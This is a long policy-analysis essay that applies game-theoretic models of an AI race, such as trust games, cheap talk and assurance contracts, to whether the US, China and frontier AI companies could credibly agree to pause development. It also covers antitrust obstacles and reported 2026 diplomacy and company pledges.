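Roussel and colleagues point out that more uncertainty about the race makes pausing easier, and in the table the cooperation threshold does fall, from 1.59 to 0.76, as σ doubles. But the range in which a request matters also narrows, from about 7.3 to 1.4. When luck plays a larger part, a state gives up less by pausing alone, so its decision depends less on its rival's answer.

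Within the range, the confidence a state needs varies widely. With σ = 0.2 and W = 1, a state with C = 1 should pause only if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will. This threshold falls to 30% at C = 1.5 and 6% at C = 2. A request to pause would therefore have to be very convincing if both governments were moderately worried, but little more than a sign of good faith would be needed if both were badly frightened.

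The states in the model move at the same time. If one could move first and let the other watch, it would not strictly have to ask for a joint pause. A responder between the thresholds prefers to pause once it sees that its rival has paused, so the proposer could pause and expect the other to follow, much as Lifland recommends for the United States. But the proposer might misjudge the responder. If the responder's C is really 0.5, it will keep racing, and a proposer with C = 1 will get 0.219 instead of the 0.275 it would have got from a joint race. Asking first is a less risky way to find out whether the responder would pause, if it answers honestly.

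Nobody knows what C is for Washington or Beijing. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, but argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the pause letter, a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't measure C, which is only how bad a catastrophe would be. People may be more worried because they think disaster is more likely, and likelihood is a separate, fixed quantity in the model. The poll respondents were also members of the public, whereas C depends on the views of the people who would decide.

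### When one side is ahead

Now suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.2, with σ = 0.2 and W = 1. Its cooperation threshold is about −0.05, so it would take part in a joint pause however mild it thought a catastrophe would be. It would pause alone if C exceeded about 0.70. The laggard would take part in a joint pause only if C exceeded about 1.57, and would pause alone only if C exceeded about 3.63.

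This leaves no trust game. Below 0.70, the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. Between 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 1.57, the leader is certain to pause, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too, without being asked.

The condition for a trust game to exist is not in the paper but follows from its formulas. The laggard's cooperation threshold has to be lower than the leader's unilateral threshold, since otherwise the leader would already be pausing alone by the time the laggard was willing to join. W cancels out of the comparison, which reduces to

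e^(Δ/σ) < s × e^((1 − s)/σ)

and, after taking logarithms,

Δ < (1 − s) + σ ln s

With s = 0.85, this means a lead below about 0.117 when σ is 0.2, and below about 0.134 when σ is 0.1. Roughly, the lead has to be smaller than the 0.15 that a laggard gains by racing against a leader that has paused. With a larger lead, the leader is still more likely than the laggard to win after pausing. There is no way to convert Δ into months, so nobody can say whether the lead between the United States and China is below the threshold.

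The range between 0.70 and 1.57 is awkward for a leader that wants an agreement. At C = 1 the payoffs are as follows:

| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.497 | 0.306 |
| Both race | 0.471 | 0.079 |

If refusing meant a joint race, the laggard would accept a joint pause, since it prefers 0.269 to 0.079. But the laggard can work out that the leader sees enough danger to pause even without an agreement, since the leader prefers 0.497 to 0.471. The laggard therefore refuses and gets 0.306.

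The leader could offer the laggard something in return for joining a pause. Joining would lower the laggard's payoff by less than 0.04 and raise the leader's by more than 0.23. These payoffs cannot be transferred like money, but there is evidently room for a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* analyses one in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. In some cases the pact needs no outside enforcement, because either side would lose by breaking it. The United States might offer China medical or energy research from its AI systems, though an American government that regards China as its main rival would find that hard to defend at home.

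How reckless a laggard becomes also depends on how hostile it is to the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, but a very hostile one that is close behind gambles by cutting corners on safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of unequal rivals. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the most advanced system exceeds what safety research can handle. In the cooperative equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader goes a limited distance beyond the safe level and then waits. If the two draw level, they advance together at the pace of safety research. So a laggard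 that refuses to stop early on can still join in restraint later. But the leader would have to be willing to give up its lead, and American officials have shown no sign of that.

Fudenberg and Koh also find the same three-part pattern as Roussel and colleagues, using a quite different model. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium; at intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria; and when the risk is high, restraint is the only one. This agreement makes it more credible that there is a middle range where the outcome depends on what the actors expect each other to do, but it doesn't show whether the real race is in that range.

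### If a pause really is a halt

What Roussel and colleagues call a pause is closer to careful development than to stopping. At parity with σ = 0.2, a state that pauses while its rival races still reaches superintelligence first 32% of the time, and if both pause, one of them still wins, without any risk. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it is uncertainty about who will win.

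*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, has a game in which pausing means not building. If neither state builds, nothing happens. If only one does, it is bound to get there first, and it then either wins or loses control. The game is a trust game when the chance of catastrophe is above

1 ÷ (1 + d)

where d is how many times worse a catastrophe is than a victory is good, both measured from the status quo. Someone who thinks catastrophe nine times as bad needs a risk above 10%.

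At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use, d has to be above about 5.7. Their threshold of 0.76 corresponds to a d of only about 2.5 when measured from the value of a joint pause. A true halt is harder to agree on because a side that races while its rival has stopped completely is guaranteed to arrive first, whereas racing against a pausing rival in their model gives only a 68% chance of arriving first.

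In the post, pausing alone is also never the best choice unless doom is certain. A state that stops alone lets its rival win the race and still faces the same risk of catastrophe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research institute, reach the same result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their game, two countries each develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated speed. If either accelerates, both bear the added risk, so a country cannot prevent that risk by being the only one to keep to the baseline speed.

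A request matters more in these two models than it does for Roussel and colleagues. However frightened the two states are, neither will stop unless it expects the other to, so no level of fear makes asking unnecessary. The disagreement is about whether a state that holds back alone can still arrive first and safely. A state with a long lead that slows down perhaps can, but one that halts indefinitely cannot.

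The paper's model also includes no loss from a joint pause, although a pause would postpone whatever good the technology could do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list cures for diseases and faster economic growth among the benefits that supporters of racing expect. In the trust game at C = 1, a joint pause gives each state a payoff only 0.025 higher than racing against a pausing rival would. If delay reduced each state's payoff by more than that, the game would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

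The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues choose it as a middle figure from surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of extinction in these surveys are often about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. The surveys did not cover how much the danger would grow if a state raced, or whether it would vanish if the state paused. With a risk of 5%, the thresholds at parity (σ = 0.2, W = 1) become about 1.21 and 1.70, so a joint pause requires more fear and the range in which a request matters is much narrower. Part of the reason is that s sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it in the model, whereas in reality a state might take large risks for very little speed.

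### Cheating and repeated play

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state makes one choice and the game ends, so neither can agree to pause and then secretly race. Real governments would watch each other for years and could respond to what they saw, which can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues show how. Let A be the value of developing AGI first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance that a country at baseline speed beats one that accelerates. In a single play, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

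(0.5 − x)(A − B)

exceeds the shared cost of acceleration, and a trust game if it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that being first is worth 10 more than being second and that x is 30%. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 2, so a cost below 2 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the countries now choose again each round until AGI arrives, with a 10% chance of arrival per round. Each promises to stay at the baseline speed until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. Cheating gives a head start for only one round, so if the profits earned along the way are the same at either speed, the expected gain from cheating falls from 2 to 0.2. Any cost above 0.2 then sustains restraint. With a 50% chance per round, the threshold is 1. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to ask for a joint pause early. Cooperation also requires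 each country to notice within a round that the other has accelerated.

Repeated play does not always help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate during the race.

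*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) deals with cheating most directly. It considers a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to pause, with each paying to monitor the other in case it secretly continues. The agreement can hold as long as neither country has to spend more on deterring cheating than the pause is worth to it. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it normally makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and a paused leader produces nothing new to learn from.

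But chips accumulate during the pause. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later in the pause has more of it and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to get there. Because the other side has less time to react, deterrence takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring were half as expensive, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it were twice as expensive, the pause could never begin. These dates come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, so if a proposer asks for an open-ended pause, the responder may want to leave it within two years unless the terms also limit chips or make inspection cheaper.

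Secrecy also makes joint restraint harder to maintain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that hides its new systems until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In both models, both sides may still race even where a pause could hold, so they still have to coordinate on the better outcome.

### How many rivals there are and what they know

The earliest of these models is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete, and each can trade safety for speed by any amount. When no team knows its own ability or anyone else's, the chance of disaster is

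1 − μ ÷ (en)

or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity (how much each minds another's success, from 0 to 1) and μ is how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. So reducing hostility might do some of the work of a pause without one, and a pause among two states should be easier to arrange than one among five.

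Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than victory by a hated rival. In Roussel and colleagues' notation, this means C = 0 when W = 1, which is below the cooperation thresholds of 0.76 and 1.59 that their formulas give for equal states at a 15% risk. Rivals with these payoffs would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The pessimistic results of Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore come partly from this assumption, which a government that considers extinction worse than defeat has reason to reject.

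They also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. That would count against joint pauses, since inspections would show each side how close the other is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify this result by letting luck affect who wins. When information is open, rivals who discover that they are far apart take fewer risks, while those who discover that they are close cut corners. Openness increases the danger only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. In one example, this happens past a point equivalent to a σ of about 0.17, which lies between the two values that Roussel and colleagues use.

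Their history supports both effects. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built as fast as it could, then found out in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up the space race, because it revealed a rival who was only slightly ahead. The United States revived a delayed satellite programme and put its own satellite into orbit four months later.

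## Making a request that others can believe

A request for a joint pause works by making each side more confident that the other will stop. But a government that intends to keep racing would also like its rival to stop and can make the same request, so the rival may learn nothing from being asked.

### When asking changes nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests of whether to believe a promise of this kind. The promise is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to keep it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who plans to keep it would want the listener to believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause fails both tests, because the speaker gains by racing whatever the listener does and wants the listener to pause even when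 the speaker plans to race.

In a trust game the promise is self-committing but may not be self-signalling. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990, in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*. Farrell and Rabin present his payoffs as a choice between hunting stags and hunting rabbits. With pausing in place of stags and racing in place of rabbits, the table is:

| | B pauses | B races |
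|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose A promises to pause. If A expects B to believe the promise and pause, A does best by keeping it, because it gets 9 if both pause and 8 if it races while B pauses. But A may be planning to race, perhaps because it doubts that B will take the risk of pausing. A still wants B to believe the promise in that case, because it gets 8 if B pauses and only 7 if B races. A would therefore ask B to pause whether or not it planned to pause itself, so the request shouldn't change B's estimate of what A will do. If B thought there was a 60% chance that A would pause, it should still think so after the request, and B does better by pausing only if that chance is above 87.5%.

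The models of AI races share this feature. In Katzke and Futerman's trust game, a state that races gets 2 if its rival pauses and 1 if its rival races. For equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model, with C = 1, the figures are 0.475 and 0.275. A competitor in a real race would almost certainly be pleased to see its rival stop.

In practice, people believe such promises more often than Aumann's reasoning implies. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) had 162 people in Barcelona, almost all of them students, play games for small sums. In games with Aumann's structure, players who could not communicate cooperated 35% of the time. When one player in each pair sent a written message before choosing, 94% of receivers cooperated after a promise to cooperate, and senders kept their promises equally often. But when senders had to choose before writing the message, a promise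 led to cooperation only about half the time, which was not statistically different from the rate without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, and about 90% of senders and receivers then defected.

Students playing for about $10 are a weak guide to how governments behave, but the effect of the order in which players choose is worth taking seriously. A proposer that asks for a pause while its next training run is under way and its new data centres are half built looks like a player who has already chosen.

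### Making a request informative

A penalty for cheating can make the request believable. Suppose that whichever side races after the other has paused loses 2 in Aumann's table. A now gets 6 by racing if B has paused, and 7 if both race. If A plans to race, it no longer wants B to pause, so it has no reason to ask. Only a sincere proposer will ask. If B faces the same penalty, it also needs less confidence that A will pause before pausing itself, 70% instead of 87.5%. Farrell and Rabin note that an invitation to form a cartel would be believable for the same reason if the punishment left a cheat worse off than having no agreement.

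A proposer can also give evidence of its sincerity by making a sacrifice first, but only if an insincere proposer would be less willing to make it. A government might stop its largest training run for three months before asking for a longer joint pause. In the example above, B starts out 60% sure that the proposer is sincere. If every sincere proposer would take this step, B should become more than 87.5% sure as long as fewer than about 21% of insincere ones would take it too. Halting a run that had already failed would not be evidence of sincerity, because an insincere government could do it just as easily.

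*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such signals may be weaker when the prize is very powerful AI. The paper is about a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but two of the difficulties it describes also apply to a pause. First, an aggressive state might accept a large loss now and break its word once it had a decisive advantage. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Second, a sincere president may have an insincere successor. The first difficulty is smaller for a joint pause, since nobody gains a decisive advantage while everyone complies. But a secret breach could bring that advantage, so a penalty large enough to deter cheating in ordinary trade might not deter it here.

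Letting outsiders inspect is informative because a party that plans to cheat has more to lose from inspection than an honest one. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, without waiting for other companies. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and to examine its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), they get desks, badges and company laptops, and may publish what they find. If such a team is already in place when a joint pause begins, it can tell rivals whether training has stopped.

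### Conditional commitments and assurance contracts

A proposer can also write the condition into the promise. "We would pause if the others did" leaves too much open to bind anyone. A usable version has to settle four things:

1. Who must join. The promise could name seven developers, for example OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A phrase such as "all serious competitors" would let any signatory find a missing one later.
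2. What triggers the pause. It might begin 14 days after the last signature, or when a model first passes an agreed test of dangerous ability.
3. Who certifies it. Somebody whom all the signatories accept has to confirm that the trigger has occurred and that each party has stopped.
4. What ends it. The pause might last a year, or until the certifier finds that agreed safeguards are in place. Each party also needs to know whether it may restart at once if another cheats.

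If every company promises to stop training once the others *have stopped*, they can all keep training forever without breaking their promises, because each is waiting for another to go first. The condition should instead be that the others *have signed*, so that the last signature binds everyone at once.

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. A familiar example is crowdfunding, where backers pay only if the total reaches a target. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, two states get 3 each from a joint pause and 2 each from a joint race. Suppose they can sign an enforceable contract that takes effect only if both sign. Each state then gets 3 if both sign and 2 otherwise. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, even though a state that paused alone would get 0.

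With more than two parties, somebody has to decide how many signatures are enough. If each of seven developers independently had an 80% chance of signing, different thresholds would give these results:

| Signatures needed | Chance of reaching the threshold | Most rivals that could still be training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | 0 |
| 6 | 58% | 1 |
| 5 | 85% | 2 |
| 4 | 97% | 3 |

With a threshold of seven, no signatory has to stop while a rival trains, because the pause doesn't begin if any developer refuses. But this gives every developer a veto, and the last to sign can demand concessions. A threshold of five makes the pause far more likely to begin, but a developer that expected five others to sign could refuse and keep training while they stopped.

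One compromise is to name some of the required signatories. If the contract needed at least five of the seven to sign, including the two leaders, it would have about a 60% chance of taking effect, and no signatory would have to pause while either leader continued. Real decisions would not be independent, so the percentages only illustrate the trade-off. Still, they suggest that a proposer who insists that everyone sign may be making a safe offer that is unlikely ever to bind it.

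### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

Among leading AI companies, Anthropic came closest to making a conditional commitment, in a post published on 4 June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The post, *When AI builds itself*, is mainly about recursive self-improvement. By then, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Favaro and Clark thought AI might design its own successors before institutions were ready, and that small faults in today's models could compound as each generation built the next.

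They wanted the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm for such questions, to help build systems that would let developers check that others had stopped. No such systems existed in June. "If such systems existed," they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The offer leaves most of the four terms above unspecified. It requires "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", but doesn't name them or say how many. It specifies no date or test that would trigger a pause, no certifier and no end. Favaro and Clark were aware of this, since they wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The wording is also weak, because "We expect that we would" only forecasts the company's behaviour. If the company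 later decided otherwise, its forecast would be wrong, but it would not have broken a promise.

Favaro and Clark also explained why the company would not go first. One laboratory could pause immediately, but they thought this would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation they wanted. They acknowledged that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that states can build ways of checking each other, but noted that such arrangements had taken decades to develop.

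The Internet Governance Project objected to the priority this plan gave research. When it promoted a neutral body to identify the culprits behind cyberattacks, it found that people knew what they had to do, and the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it. This is a fair criticism, since the plan begins with research and conversations. But better ways to check compliance would make it less risky for states to commit, so the research is still relevant.

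Rivals did not take up the offer in June. OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Rivals responded much more warmly to a smaller request in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours of Amodei publishing his first essay on pacing, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had written that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct. Altman also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators.

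But Amodei's essay defined pacing as less than a halt to training, so the three men had not agreed to the pause Anthropic described in June. Their agreement on speed was also weak evidence of what they would do, since it named no limit that any of them could later be seen to break. The promise about evaluators was better evidence, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has let the evaluators in.

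### Starting with companies or with their researchers

David Krueger's sequence starts with a conditional pause among companies, then extends it to the United States and China, and then to the rest of the world. Each stage would provide evidence that supports the next. A president who knew that the American companies had already accepted a pause on paper could offer one to China without fearing an industry revolt, and Chinese officials would have more reason to believe the offer.

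The sequence depends on the condition the companies set for pausing. If American companies would stop as soon as all of them had signed, the first stage would leave the United States pausing while China raced, which Krueger wants to avoid. Their pledge would therefore have to take effect only once Chinese developers were bound too. Until then, it would be useful as a public record of the terms the companies would accept, but it would not slow anything down.

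*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that the AI governance research centre GovAI published in 2023, proposes an earlier scheme that does not require everyone to stop everything. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it, and other developers receive notice and pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds. The scheme defines when a pause starts and ends much more clearly than Anthropic's offer does. The paper describes four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a collective agreement among developers, separate contracts with a shared auditor, and a legal duty. The scheme covers only developers that take part, so a Chinese laboratory outside it could continue the work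 that the others had stopped.

A May 2026 proposal would bypass company leaders. Individual researchers would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some number of months if enough of their peers across all the frontier laboratories made the same pledge. They could take unpaid leave or keep coming to work but work only on safety. A website would publish the number of signatories at each company, identified by a code letter, so that the public could see the total grow and signatories would know when the pledge was close to taking effect. Organisers would first survey researchers on what terms they could accept.

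This is an assurance contract among individual researchers, who need one because anyone who walks out alone will probably lose their job and change nothing. Those on American work visas would have 60 days to find another sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. These risks would make a long list of signatories stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, though anonymity weakens that evidence by making it safer to sign. The organisers would also have to verify, without exposing anyone to their employer, that each signatory works at a frontier laboratory. Walkouts may also be losing their power, because a company where AI writes most of the code might be able to continue training for some time without the people who left.

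### When an agreement to pause may be unlawful

Farrell and Rabin give another example of talk that may not be sincere. One of two dominant companies tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The speaker wants the other company to cut its output whether or not it plans to cut its own, so in theory the listener should ignore the offer. Antitrust law still treats such conversations as dangerous, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports the law. An AI company that asks another for a joint pause is making the same kind of offer.

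Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

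Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An engineers' association argued to the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the companies. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal administration cannot restrain.

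The legal risk depends on the design. A company that decides by itself to pause has made no agreement, so Felstead sees little risk in the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The collective agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The terms that make a conditional commitment believable, such as notification, inspection and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an unlawful agreement exists.

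Felstead wrote in June, and by 21 September someone had filed an antitrust lawsuit alleging that four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is only an allegation, but it shows that the legal risk is real.

There are several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could issue guidance on when a court should judge a safety pause by the rule of reason, though this would not stop private suits. Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks. A US waiver would not cover Europe, and Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual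 exemptions in 2004. Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he also considers it the least likely in the near term.

Others distrust the request itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the demand for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes but does not want the industry to police itself, least of all with the winning company in charge. A statute would meet this objection better than a waiver, because legislators would set the limits. It would also change Krueger's sequence, since company leaders could each say publicly what law they would accept and leave the binding agreement to governments.

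### Whether the offer costs anything

Anthropic's June proposal met with the suspicion that the theory of cheap talk predicts. Farrell and Rabin write that people who hear a claim naturally ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Gary Marcus pointed to a ready answer, the company's planned sale of shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for the sale the week before and had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion. In February it had also dropped a safety pledge that could have required it to stop training alone. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also sets the call for a pause beside the share sale.

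In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he does not think the call is genuine and that Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. He puts the chance of any slowdown at zero because he thinks Musk would never agree to one. Musk's endorsement of a slowdown in September makes that forecast look less reliable, although endorsing one is much easier than carrying it out.

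Marcus's version of the charge, that the proposal is cost-free, is correct but incomplete. A conditional offer costs little if nobody accepts it, so a company can offer to do something it could not afford to do alone. The expected cost depends on how likely others are to accept. Suppose that a joint pause would cost an insincere company 100 and that looking responsible is worth 5. If the company would really have to stop, bluffing is worthwhile only while the chance of acceptance is below 5%. If it could escape by disputing whether its conditions had been met, bluffing would be worthwhile at almost any odds. The vagueness of the June offer is therefore a bigger problem than its low cost.

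A joint pause would benefit the leading company by preserving its lead. That gives rivals a reason to refuse, but it also makes the leader's promise to pause easier to believe, because the leader has some reason to keep it.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a different test the night Amodei's September essay came out. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know it was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they bind. Slowing down alone would be evidence of sincerity, but refusing to do so is not evidence of bad faith, because in a trust game even a sincere player races when it expects the other to race.

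A fairer test would be for Anthropic to publish a pledge with the missing terms and sign it first. The pledge would state which developers must join, how many signatures are needed, who the certifier is and what the conditions for restarting are. To limit the antitrust risk, Anthropic could make the pledge take effect only under a law or treaty. As Marcus says, the company would have lost almost nothing if nobody else signed. If enough others did, it could no longer decide afterwards what its conditions meant.

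## How Washington and Beijing have answered so far

Public reports of the 2026 talks between the United States and China do not mention either government asking for a pause. Companies, their employees, researchers and campaigners have called for one, but they cannot commit a state to it. So neither government has had an offer from the other to accept or refuse. Any estimate of the odds of a pause has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the smaller AI measures the two governments have agreed on and what their officials say when journalists ask about slowing down.

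### What the two governments have agreed

The closest thing to a government request was far more modest. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately reply, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

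Beijing agreed within a week. President Xi Jinping was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and China's official news agency, Xinhua, then published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up an AI Dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, to meet again in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents, but nothing on the list limits what either country may build.

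American officials did not claim much more. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Another official compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not stop either from racing. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), though Xinhua's list still called it AI.

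The channel took shape slowly. On 10 November Bessent told a New York audience that the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

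Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not explain what these are, so they are weak evidence until one of the governments publishes them.

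Beijing's quick acceptance of the incident channel shows that it will accept an American proposal on AI when the proposal is narrow and leaves out chips. This is only weak evidence about whether it would agree to a pause. The channel doesn't slow anyone's AI development or give inspectors access to data centres, so a government that intended to develop AI as fast as possible would have accepted it too.

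There are more hopeful ways to read these small steps. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to talk regularly. A government that wanted to propose a pause could now do so in the AI talks, which began within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The trade setting could help that government, because officials who already bargain over tariffs could offer something in return for a pause, but it could also tie the pause to every other trade dispute.

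### What Trump has rejected

Trump has consistently resisted new AI rules. In September he refused to slow AI development while America was ahead of China. During Xi's visit, according to Mills, he said of regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

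None of this answers the offer of a verified pause that also binds China. Trump usually objects that restrictions would give China an edge. That is a good objection to pausing alone, but a much weaker one to a joint pause, because China would stop too. His opposition to global rules comes closer to a refusal, since a pause among the leading states would in effect be a global rule. But he might see a private bargain with Xi differently from a regime run by an international body, and he evidently likes making deals with Xi.

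The administration has not formally refused a joint pause, but it has shown no interest in asking for one. At present, that matters more than anything Beijing has said, because Beijing cannot agree to a request Washington hasn't made.

### Beijing's replies to Amodei

China responded most harshly to Amodei's essay of 12 September. In it, he called for a slowdown and an end to sales of powerful chips, and asked Washington to withhold chip-making equipment from China and crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry took this as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony", according to Stan. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the same day that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound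 global AI governance* (2026).

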